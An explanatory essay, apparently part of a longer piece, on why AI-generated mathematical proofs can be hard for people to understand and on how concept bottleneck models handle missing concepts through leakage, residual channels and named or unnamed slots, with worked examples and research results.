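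These figures are rough. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically, mostly by the names of files and results. For two of the other proofs, the sorting was even cruder. The online map of the files used a different automatic method, which agreed with a language model's reading of each file only about half the time. Breadth may also partly reflect how much background theory each project had to write for itself.

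Still, the measurements agree with what the number theorists noticed. Zador recalls that in March 2026 Tao expected a problem like this to need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. So far the proof looks more like a new connection. The Lean and Mathlib communities refer to its "new ideas", but that phrase would also cover a new combination of known theories.

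### A proof 200 times shorter

Volunteers first tried to shrink the proof by deleting code that the final theorem never uses. According to Jay, this could save only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau, with colleagues and Claude, posted a complete rewrite called *grh-lean*. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000 lines with explanatory notes. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

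The rewrite shows that more than 99.5% of the original length was unnecessary. Alpöge had guessed, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". The original line count was therefore a poor measure of the argument's complexity.

A machine-written Lean proof can run to millions of lines and still correspond to an argument that people already understand. In 2026 Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic says took 11 days and 13 million lines. Specialists have had a proof of that theorem they can follow since the 1990s.

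Jay estimated that 76,000 lines might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. He assumed that the original came to 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's joke. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because the compact code is probably denser than the original, but specialists can work through a few hundred or even a thousand pages.

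A short proof can still be hard to understand, just as a short program that plays a chess ending perfectly is little help to a human player. The compact edition minimises lines, which can leave out guidance a reader needs, and the edition meant for readers is about four times as long. Claude also helped with the rewriting, so the reduction does not show that anyone had understood the argument. It would be better evidence if a number theorist could explain, without consulting the code, why the ceiling holds and what would go wrong without one of the tools.

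### An AI result that people simplified in days

The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell in October 2026, and people made sense of the result much sooner. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. There are faster methods, but the hypothesis held that every method needs at least about

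2^(δn)

steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed δ greater than 0. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof in Lean. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

So a proof can come from an AI system with a Lean certificate and still be one that people can quickly rework. The subject may have made this easier, because a fast method for solving the puzzle is enough to refute the hypothesis, and people can try a method on small examples. The Riemann proof has no comparable shortcut, since a reader needs to know several advanced theories to understand its central estimate.

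How well people understand a proof also depends on how it is presented. Alpöge and two collaborators released three AI-assisted results on the same day, though not all three people worked on each. Tao ranked the results by how well people had digested them. The best digested, about an equation for idealised fluids, came with a proof written for people to read. The second, about the Navier–Stokes equations for more realistic fluids, had a clear general strategy but needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. The ranking partly reflects how much explanation people had written, so it doesn't measure how hard the ideas are.

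### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) distinguishes logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check, from intelligible proofs, which give people ideas they can grasp, share and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write a very long one without first understanding its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a genuine proof must be both, and that OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations in September had so far provided an answer rather than a solution.

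De Toffoli and Duede's case in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* is partly about trust. They point out that a reader can in principle check an ordinary proof without relying on anyone else's word, whereas someone who accepts the Riemann proof today relies on software. But they acknowledge that mathematicians already trust each other's results outside their own specialities, and several independent checkers are probably more reliable than one tired referee.

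A stronger reason to want intelligible proofs is that they are more useful. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding cannot work out which questions to ask. A number theorist who knew only that the Riemann hypothesis is true could rely on the many results that assume it, but would not know how to adapt the method of proof to a related problem.

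De Toffoli and Duede also recognise the opposite failure, a readable argument that does not establish its conclusion. On the day Alpöge released the Lean code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a colleague's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the proof, according to Torres.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao treats understanding a proof as a later stage of the work that produces it. People or machines generate a proof and verify it. Someone then explains it clearly, other mathematicians absorb it into their own work, and eventually it enters the textbooks, often in a better form. On this view, it is unsurprising that nobody understood the Riemann proof in its first weeks. Tao expected people to need time to digest it, and noted that they could at least ask Alpöge for help.

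But Tao warns of "proof indigestion", in which verified proofs pile up faster than people can write them up and absorb them. He also considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. De Toffoli and Duede agree with this and differ from Tao mostly in emphasis. Neither side argues that people cannot understand the ideas in these proofs. The word "empty" in De Toffoli and Duede's title seems too strong for a correct proof that specialists are still analyzing.

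Tao also raises a problem that more explanatory text may not solve. Proofs written by people tend to show where the writer struggled, for instance in an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. Readers learn from these traces where to slow down, which helps to pass on a field's tacit knowledge. A polished machine-written text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. A formal proof can therefore state every logical step and still omit the sense of what matters that an expert would want to convey.

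### Size, unnamed ideas or a human limit?

The evidence so far best fits the explanation that the proof is hard to understand because it has too many parts to follow at once, though the parts themselves are familiar. Much of the proof consists of known theories, and Lean can trace the terms in each step back to their definitions. The longest chain of dependent files has 203 links. Checking any one step is much easier than seeing why the whole sequence works, as in the chess ending of two bishops against a knight.

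Nobody has tested this diagnosis directly. A test could start with Rubinstein's guide, which works through the simplest case of the construction in full. If number theorists understand that case but not larger ones, the obstacle is probably the construction's size.

Some of the difficulty may come from unnamed ideas. Rubinstein calls the central inequality "(M)", and the illustrated guide to the proof's architecture calls what appears to be the same step the "window estimate". People can state the inequality but have no established term for it. The thirteen unproved statements may contain more important ideas. A good new concept could make the proof much easier to follow, as the natural slope did for knots.

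Nothing yet suggests that the proof contains structure inaccessible to humans. A failure to understand it within two weeks is weak evidence of what specialists could do in five years. They can also ask Claude to explain the steps, with less risk of being misled than in other subjects, because Lean can check whether each claimed step is valid. A radiologist, by contrast, may have no independent way to check a model's account of a faint pattern in an X-ray.

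The finished proof is also limited evidence about Claude, because it records the steps that worked but not how Claude came to try them during months of work with Alpöge. Claude may reliably recognise promising approaches in a way that no mathematician does, and the proof would not show this, just as a chess move does not show why a network chose it. To find out, researchers would have to look for this ability in Claude's activations and try to teach it to people, as Schut and colleagues did with chess concepts from AlphaZero.

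## What happens to a concept layer when a concept it needs is missing?

When a concept layer lacks a concept the task needs, for whatever reason, the model can be less accurate, leak information through the named concepts, or rely on a residual channel. One model can do all three.

### How complete is a list of concepts?

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed an early measure of completeness. They feed the later layers of a trained network only what the concept scores can tell them, and see how much of the network's accuracy survives:

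completeness = (A_concepts − A_guess) / (A_network − A_guess),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores, A_network is the accuracy of the whole network and A_guess is the accuracy of random guessing. If these are 80%, 90% and 50%, the completeness is 30/40, or 0.75.

A single missing concept can be enough to produce a low completeness score. Suppose ten coins are tossed, and the answer is "yes" if an odd number land heads. A person who sees only nine of the coins can do no better than guess, so nine of the ten concepts together have a completeness of 0, and adding the tenth raises it to 1.

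Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, defined completeness in terms of information instead:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. C is 1 when the image x says nothing about the answer y beyond what the concepts c already say. In their experiments with bird photographs, C reached 1 before the list was long enough to give the best possible predictions from recorded concepts. Some of the remaining concepts described things the photograph did not show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a list is incomplete if any uncertainty about the answer remains once the concepts are known.

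### A worked example

Suppose that the severity of a disease, y, is the sum of two quantities:

y = c + u.

The concept layer includes c but not u. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), and the correlation between them is 0.6. The best linear prediction of y multiplies c by

Cov(y, c) / Var(c) = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

The variance of y is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2, and the variance of the prediction is 1.6² = 2.56. The layer therefore explains 80% of the variance with one of the two concepts.

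But 1.6 is the wrong weight for c itself. If two patients have the same u and their values of c differ by 1, their severity differs by 1, while their predictions differ by 1.6. The extra 0.6 is a guess about u, so a doctor who lowers c by 1 to see how much this finding matters will see the output change too much.

The guess is useful if the doctor is correcting a misreading and knows nothing about u, because the true value of c is also evidence about u. In that case, 1.6 is the right change on average. A layer without u gives the same response in both situations, so the doctor has to know which one applies.

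The guess also depends on the correlation staying the same. If c and u are unrelated at another hospital, a model with the old weight of 1.6 explains only 32% of the variance, whereas a weight of 1 would explain 50%.

Parisini and colleagues, who described the flatworlder with no concept of depth, proved a general version of this result for any number of named and missing concepts. If the quantities follow normal distributions, their formula also gives the accuracy of predicting whether y is above or below average:

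accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(explained variance / unexplained variance).

| Correlation between c and u | Weight on c | Variance explained | Above or below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 80% | 85% correct |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 75% correct |
| −0.6 | 0.4 | 20% | 65% correct |

When the correlation is zero, the layer explains much less, but its weight on c is exactly right. High accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether people can safely adjust a model's concepts by hand.

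### How information leaks through named concepts

The example assumes that c encodes only the named concepts. In practice, most concept layers use "soft" values, such as a 93% probability that an animal has fur, which can also carry other information. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that must tell cats from dogs using only "fur" and "tail", which both animals have. During training, the network can learn to make "fur" slightly more probable than "tail" for cats, and the reverse for dogs. Each value is still roughly correct, but the last stage of the model can identify the animal by checking which value is higher.

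In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage happens even when nothing in training rewards it. They removed all fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer to both was always "no". They froze this network and trained a second one to predict from the two probabilities whether the digit was odd or even. The second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. It could do better because the probabilities reflect how closely an image resembles a four or a five, and some digits resemble them more than others.

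In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needed. The answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, and the model had named concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two named values also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably pick up the missing concept and sometimes contained information about the named ones.

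Leakage can be extreme when training puts little weight on the concepts. One of Havasi and colleagues' bird models identified the species correctly in 82.1% of photographs, but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1%. Correcting the attributes by hand made such models worse, because setting a value to exactly 0 or 1 erases any other information it carried. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage can be difficult to detect because it doesn't lower accuracy.

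These bird models had a complete list of attributes, so leakage does not prove that a concept is missing. Havasi and colleagues blamed the leakage on predicting each attribute separately, because a model that does this cannot express that, say, fur and scales never occur together. They built a model that predicts the attributes one after another, using the earlier predictions to make the later ones, and passes on only a "yes" or "no" for each. It identified the species almost as well (81.7%) and got all 112 attributes right for 81.4% of photographs.

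Rounding concept values to "yes" or "no" removes most of the room for leakage, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a surprising amount about an image. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the answer that soft values lose when rounded. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps soft values but adds a training penalty for any information about the image that the task doesn't need. The penalty greatly reduced leakage in six kinds of model and made them more accurate.

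A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs. One had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer directly from the image, so its concepts didn't have to carry extra information.

### Residual channels and their cost

A residual channel can carry the missing information separately from the named concepts. The last stage of the model receives the named concepts c and some additional, unlabelled values r, so that y = f(c, r). In the worked example, if the model learned to represent u in r, the prediction would be exact and the weight on c would fall to its correct value of 1.

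However, nothing forces r to learn only u. It could learn the whole answer and make the named concepts redundant. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this by replacing r with values that do not depend on the image and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored poorly, relying on r even when adding two handwritten digits, a task that requires only the named concepts (the digits themselves).

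Some models need the residual even when no concept is missing. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two can express this rule, so a model whose last stage is a weighted sum has to use the residual to combine them.

Debot and Marra reduce the model's reliance on the residual by penalising differences between predictions made with and without it. One of their models predicted whether people in photographs looked young. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights were on unlabelled values. With it, the largest weights were on concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. Accuracy falls more when the list of concepts is too short, since the model then needs the information it is penalised for using. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler method, switching off the whole residual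 at random during training.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate the extra information. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage "benign" if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds the penalty

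L_int = average of L_Y(f(c_true, r), y),

which is the error in the answer after someone has corrected every named concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the 200 bird species with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A model with 500 unlabelled values identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for a strict concept bottleneck, and it responded better to corrections. It also seemed to use the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the strict model's top five. Two training runs of the strict model agreed on 4.5, while a version with the residual but without the penalty agreed with the strict model on only 2.0.

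This is good evidence that corrections can still be useful when a model has a residual, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model's answers. The 500 unlabelled values could each have a small weight and still matter a great deal together, and the higher accuracy suggests that they did. As Debot and Marra note, a model can respond well to corrections while much of its information comes through the residual.

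Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model's explanations are also partial when concepts are missing, so it offers no advantage to offset its lower accuracy. But if a strict bottleneck passes on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, those named values fully determine its answer, even if it misidentifies the bird. With a residual, a person who checks every concept may still not know why the model chose one species over another.

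*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that correcting only some of the concepts can still do harm, even when the leakage meets the conditions for being benign. The penalty L_int is based on the assumption that a person corrects all of them, which a busy radiologist is unlikely to do.

### Letting a correction update the residual

In most residual designs, correcting a named concept leaves the residual unchanged. That can be a mistake, because whatever caused the model to misread c may have caused it to misread u too. Marcou and colleagues designed residual stochastic concept bottleneck models to deal with this. For each image, the model estimates the named and residual values together with how its uncertainties about them are related, using a joint normal distribution. With one of each, a correction from c to c′ changes the residual to

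r′ = r + (Cov(r, c) / Var(c)) · (c′ − c).

In the worked example, suppose the model estimates that c = 2 and that the residual r, which stands for u, is 1, so it predicts a severity of 3. The errors in these estimates each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. When a doctor corrects c to 1, the model lowers r by 0.6 to 0.4, and the prediction falls to 1.4. It would have fallen only to 2 if r had stayed the same. The total change is 1.6, as before, but the model now separates the effect of c from its revised estimate of u. If it had already estimated u from the image with little uncertainty, the covariance would be close to zero and the correction would barely change r.

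Marcou and colleagues tested the design on bird species with 22 of 112 attributes and on 50 kinds of animal with 9 of 85. Their model had 20 residual values.

| Correct answers before any corrections | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck without a residual | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Residual stochastic model | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
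| Simple classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The last row shows that the list of nine attributes is too short for the animals, since even perfect knowledge of them gives only 76.2%, well below the ordinary network. But for the birds, the 22 attributes would be enough for 84.9% if the model read them correctly. Much of the strict models' poor performance on birds therefore comes from misread attributes, with too few others to compensate. The residual helps with these errors as well as with the missing concepts.

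When the researchers corrected all 22 bird attributes, the residual model's accuracy rose above 90%. The attributes alone allowed less than that, so the residual was adding something useful. Training with a version of the L_int penalty mattered most when the residual was large. Without the penalty, correcting the attributes hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 residual values.

The contribution of the updating itself is less clear. The new model did better than an older design after only a few corrections, but the two did about equally well once people had corrected most of the bird attributes. The older design represents each concept by a long list of numbers and does not update a residual in this way. Marcou and colleagues also warn that the model may learn only weak links between its uncertainties about the concepts and the residual, so that corrections barely change the residual.

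### When a missing concept makes the named ones conflict

Sometimes a missing concept makes the named concepts seem to contradict each other, as the missing concept of depth did for the flatworlder. Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration, a term they borrow from physics.

To find such conflicts, the researchers compare the directions that represent named concepts in a network's activations with the unlabelled directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. Let Z be the similarity between two named concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unlabelled direction. All three range from −1 to 1. The three directions are frustrated if

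sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ · S₂).

For the flatworlder, Z is negative because the distances to the two poles normally move in opposite directions. S₁ and S₂ are also negative, because depth reduces both distances, so their product is positive. The frustration of a pair of named concepts is the largest value of |S₁ · S₂| among the unlabelled directions that conflict with that pair, or 0 if there are none. The layer's score is the average frustration over all pairs.

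A difference between two directions counts in the similarities only to the extent that it affects the answer, especially in borderline cases. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, the score was significantly higher for the round Earth, where depth causes the conflict. The weighting was essential, because ordinary geometric similarity did not distinguish between the two. In further simulations, frustration made concept bottleneck models less accurate without making the task harder for ordinary networks.

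Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts and sentiment intensity left out. The other was to tell gulls from terns by their white upperparts and gull-like shape, leaving out whether the wings had a solid pattern. In both tasks, frustration between the two named concepts was higher when the third concept was missing than when the researchers restored it.

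These results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0488 for both). The researchers had also picked concepts they already knew would conflict, so the tests do not show how often the score would reveal a gap that nobody suspected. The score would miss many gaps, since a missing concept can matter a great deal without causing a conflict. The worked example has only one named concept, so it cannot show any frustration.

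### Why the symptoms do not identify the kind of gap

These measurements don't depend on whether people can name, learn or understand the missing concept. In the worked example, the layer would explain 80% of the variance and give c a weight of 1.6 whether u was unnamed, tacit or inaccessible. The figures would also be the same if u were the patient's age and the designers had forgotten to include it.

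In experiments, researchers usually create a gap by removing an ordinary concept, such as a wing pattern or the intensity of a sentiment, from a list. The missing concept has a name and the researchers have the labels for it, even though the resulting leakage, frustration or loss of accuracy looks like the discovery of something unknown.

Yeh and colleagues suggested that if an automatic method finds a set of concepts that is nearly complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain. But a direction in a network can also look meaningless because the method has mixed several familiar concepts together, or because nobody has yet shown people the right examples. The completeness score would be the same in all three cases, and only trying to teach people what the direction represents could tell them apart.

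## What should a designer do about each kind of gap?

Once researchers have tried to teach people a missing concept, a designer has some idea of who could check its value. The designer should use this to decide how to add the concept to the layer, because a named value that nobody can check makes a model look easier to correct than it is.

### Discover first, name afterwards

A designer cannot list an unnamed concept in advance, so the candidates have to come from the model. Many concept layers that need no human labels still start from a list of terms and look for matching patterns in a network, so they find only concepts that already have names. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Sukrut Rao and others reversed the order in 2024, using a sparse autoencoder to find concepts in a network's activations and naming them afterwards.

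The easiest way to name a discovered concept is to use CLIP, a model that represents images and their captions in similar ways. Software compares the concept with many words and picks the closest one. That word may not cover exactly the same things as the concept. For example, a concept that responds to anything red and round might get the name "apple".

*AnyBottle* also names concepts last, but first selects the few that a task needs. It starts with a pool of thousands of unnamed candidates from a sparse autoencoder and an opaque classifier, called the teacher, which already does the task well. The concept layer then grows one concept at a time. In each round, the method

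- fits a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs and records the remaining error, R
- takes the inputs with the largest errors and finds the parts of them that influenced the teacher but not the concept layer
- makes a shortlist of candidates that are active in those parts
- adds the candidate with the highest score.

The score of candidate j is

s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖,

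where c_j lists how active the candidate is on every input. A candidate scores highly if its activity closely follows the errors that remain. In a task with ten classes of everyday images, the 11th round added a concept for toothed chains, which improved the recognition of chainsaws. The 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

After the selection, the method trains the final classifier on lists cut off at random points, so that the classifier can answer from only the first few concepts. It needed two active concepts to be 90% confident that a photograph showed a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% confidence on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

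Across six image tasks, the small layers matched the teacher's accuracy or came within two percentage points of it. On five of the six, they used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a classifier with access to the whole pool. When Stammer and colleagues picked concepts at random instead of using the selection procedure, the layers needed 231 concepts on average rather than 145, and fell 2.1 points behind the teacher rather than 0.4. On text, the method used 100 concepts and correctly identified the role of sentences in medical abstracts 76.0% of the time, compared with 73.6% for a classifier that used 25,893.

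Skin lesions were harder. The layer needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. A dermatologist could not check that many values for each patient. The teacher was also weak on this task, which limits what the method can learn from the teacher.

A designer should not assume that the selected concepts are good. The method selects whatever reproduces the teacher's answers, including any shortcuts the teacher takes, and it cannot find a concept missing from the pool. The pool may also be unreliable. Guide Labs, which sells an alternative to sparse autoencoders, points to research in which random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as trained ones on common tests. Other research found that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start gave different features. It would be sensible to run the discovery several times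 and keep the concepts that reappear.

### What a familiar label can hide

Toothed chains and small spheres are familiar, so ordinary words describe them well. For less familiar concepts, the closest existing word may mislead. Suppose a slot, meaning one value in the concept layer, responds to a fine texture in the bone, and the software labels it "bone thinning". A radiologist who knows the patient's bone density is normal would then set the value to zero, erasing a correct reading of the texture.

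Tests on text suggest that labels often convey a concept's general theme but not its boundaries. Stammer and colleagues had one language model describe each concept from the documents that activated it most. A second model used only that description to predict how strongly other documents would activate the concept. The correlation between predicted and actual values averaged 0.47 for news topics and 0.53 for medical abstracts. A correlation of 0.5 means the predictions account for only a quarter of the variation. People given the same descriptions might predict better or worse than the second model.

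A demonstration of Clarity, a chat service that Guide Labs launched in June 2026, shows how much a concept's label can leave out. Clarity runs on the language model *Steerling-8B* and lets users strengthen or suppress the model's concepts. When someone asked it to describe a computer scientist, the answer described a man. Suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the answer gender-neutral. Guide Labs presents this as a success, but the label gives users no reason to expect an effect on gender. The same setting might have other effects that nobody has looked for.

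A designer can name concepts more carefully when there are only a few dozen. An AI agent can edit images to test, for instance, whether a concept depends on colour or shape. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person also check each name, and they list verifying the automatic names as future work.

A stronger check is to quiz people who have read the description, as in the four-part test. If they do well, anyone who reads the description can check and correct the slot like any other. If no existing word fits, a new word with a definition is safer than an old word that nearly fits. The main drawback is the work of finding and testing a description. The description may also leave out part of what the model detects, and that part could still affect the output under the new name.

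### Defining a slot by examples

For a tacit concept, the designer can use labelled cases instead of a definition. The designer can ask experts to judge several hundred X-rays and train a slot to match their answers, or use decisions that experts have already made. Spangher and colleagues preferred records of past decisions to specially collected ratings because people also learn a field's norms by observing what it rewards. But a past decision may have had other causes. For example, a surgeon might have postponed an operation because the patient was ill, rather than because the knee looked good.

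The examples define a single concept only if the experts agree about them, and the raw percentage of agreement can be flattering. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two radiologists each call 20% of knees "bad" and agree on 85% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so κ is 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53. They have achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

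What to do about a low value depends on its cause, which the designer can investigate by showing each expert the same images again a month later. If the experts often contradict their own earlier answers, the labels are noisy and averaging will help. When the correlation between any two experts' ratings is r and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k experts is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

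With r = 0.5, averaging the judgments of four experts raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. But if each expert is consistent and they still disagree, they may be applying different concepts, and the average would be a mixture that none of them uses. The experts could discuss the disputed cases until they agree, or the layer could have a separate slot for each concept.

Intervention still works if an expert does it. The expert may only be able to say that a joint looks bad, but the model needs a number for that concept. Marcou and colleagues convert a "yes" into the 95th percentile of the probabilities the model gave the concept during training, and a "no" into the 5th. If the model rarely goes above 0.7 for "looks bad", a "yes" sets the value to about 0.7. The final stage of the model then receives a number within the concept's usual range.

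A reader without the training cannot check the slot against a written definition. They can still examine the labelled examples the designer used, the agreement between experts, and the slot's accuracy on new cases that other experts judged independently. These records can show that the slot follows expert judgement in general, but the reader has to ask an expert whether it is right about a particular knee.

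Replacing the experts' judgement with a checklist that anyone can apply can change what the slot measures. Spangher and colleagues found that the more weight a model puts on written criteria, the more it loses the preferences that the criteria do not capture. The reverse did not happen. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

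Designers can still give each criterion its own slot, as long as they don't label the total as the expert's judgement. When collecting labels, it is safer to ask experts for their overall verdict before they fill in a checklist, because the checklist could influence the verdict.

For judgements that written criteria capture poorly, Spangher and colleagues suggest keeping people involved. In a concept layer, the designer could leave the slot for such a judgement empty and have an expert enter the value for each case. The model would then only combine the expert's judgement with the other concepts. This avoids the risk that the model learns the wrong concept from the examples, but an expert has to assess every case.

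### When nobody can judge the value

Naming an inaccessible structure gives false reassurance. A radiologist who sees a slot called "joint stress pattern" will assume that someone can tell when it is wrong. Changing the slot's value still changes the output, but nobody has any reason to prefer one value to another. The designer can leave the structure out, confine it to a residual channel, or let the model use it freely and check the outputs by other means.

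Leaving the structure out gives the clearest guarantee. In a strict bottleneck with only yes-or-no concepts, a person who has checked every named value knows everything the final stage used, although the answer may still be wrong. Soft values weaken this guarantee because they can leak information beyond the named concepts. How much accuracy is lost by leaving the structure out depends on the task. In the earlier worked example, omitting one of the two quantities left 20% of the variation in severity unexplained.

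A residual channel keeps the accuracy, and the designer can report how much of each answer came through it. This share is easiest to calculate when the final stage adds up contributions, but even then there are several ways to do it. Suppose the named concepts contribute +5 and −4 and the residual contributes +1, so the total is 2. The residual is half of the total, but only a tenth of all the contributions, ignoring signs. A designer who reports "10%" should say how they calculated it. It is also useful to report whether the answer would change without the residual, because a small contribution can decide a close case.

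At best, people can learn from the reported share how much an answer depends on something they cannot check, but not whether the residual is right. A hospital could use the share to set a rule, such as sending a case to a specialist whenever the residual changes the recommendation.

Correcting the named concepts can make the residual harder to supervise. In the design by Marcou and colleagues, correcting a concept also updates the residual. If the residual contains inaccessible structure, a radiologist who corrects a concept also changes values they cannot judge.

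How much checking the outputs can guarantee varies between fields. In mathematics, Lean can verify every proof, however the AI system found it, so a structure that nobody understands does no harm to the correctness of the result. In medicine, the best available check is usually a comparison with what happened to earlier patients. If a model makes no errors in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about

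3/n.

With 300 cases, that is 1%. The figure applies only to similar patients and similar X-rays, so a new scanner could invalidate it. It is also an average, and does not explain why the model reached its answer for a particular person.

A designer who checks outputs can still use the other two options. A hospital might take old X-rays whose outcomes it already knows, test a model with a residual on them, and use a strict bottleneck instead if the residual doesn't improve the results. For a decision that someone must be able to contest point by point, a strict bottleneck may be preferable even if it is less accurate.

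### A language model with slots that people did not name

At least one language model reserves most of its concept slots for concepts without human names. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the design behind *Steerling-8B*. An ordinary language model passes its internal state straight to the stage that chooses the next word. Here the model first rebuilds the state from concepts:

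h̄ = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j.

Each k_i is the strength of a concept that people supplied, each u_j is the strength of one the model discovered, and K_i and U_j are the lists of numbers that represent those concepts. The training data contains labels on whole passages for the supplied concepts, such as "legal" or "apology", but no labels for the discovered ones. Training pushes the discovered concepts to represent whatever the supplied ones leave out, and penalises overlap between the two groups.

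The final stage only adds up contributions, so the contribution of concept i to the score of a possible next word y is exactly

k_i · (K_i · w_y),

where w_y is the list of numbers for that word. This explains the last step completely. It does not explain how the rest of the network arrived at k_i.

The model that Guide Labs released in February 2026 also has a residual, and three-quarters of its concept slots started without a human name. Guide Labs reports that over 84% of the contribution to the model's output comes from concepts, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the 84% combines supplied and discovered concepts, and Guide Labs does not appear to have published separate figures for the two.

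The only separate estimate is in *Can You See What's Inside?* by Morishige (2026), an engineer who ran the model at home on one sentence, "Python is a popular programming language". The supplied concepts accounted for 7% to 18% at each word, and the discovered concepts for most of the rest. One sentence is very weak evidence, and Morishige seems to have measured shares of the model's internal state rather than of its output, so the figures can't be compared directly with the 84%. If they are typical, though, the model relies mainly on concepts that nobody chose.

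Most of these concepts may still be easy to understand. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts for British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, and typing errors. The designers could have listed all of these ordinary concepts. They fill vocabulary gaps, but they are not evidence that the model has learned anything people don't know.

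Guide Labs names a discovered concept by looking at the words it makes the model most likely to produce and using their theme as the label, if they have a clear one. This shows how the concept affects the output but not which texts activate it, so the label could misdescribe what the model has recognised. Most discovered concepts scored about 0.20 to 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's representations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for supplied ones. A language model rated the two groups as about equally clear and useful, but it saw only their labels and most typical words.

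People can change the output through a named slot, within limits. When Morishige asked the model to complete a sentence about renting an apartment, it wrote about location. When Morishige strengthened a concept for the legal relations between tenants and landlords, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction, but at settings of 3 or more, the output became repeated words. Clarity's users find concepts by typing a word into a search box, which doesn't help much when a concept has no good name.

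### One knee, three designs

Three features from the invented study of medical students would each need a different treatment in the same model. The designer of a model that predicts knee replacements could give the bone texture a new name and a definition, use radiologists' labels to define the look of the whole joint, and confine the relation among brightness values, which no student learned, to a residual.

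Suppose the final stage adds the contributions to a starting value of −2.0 and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). The invented contributions for one patient are as follows.

| Part of the model | Contribution | Who can check it |
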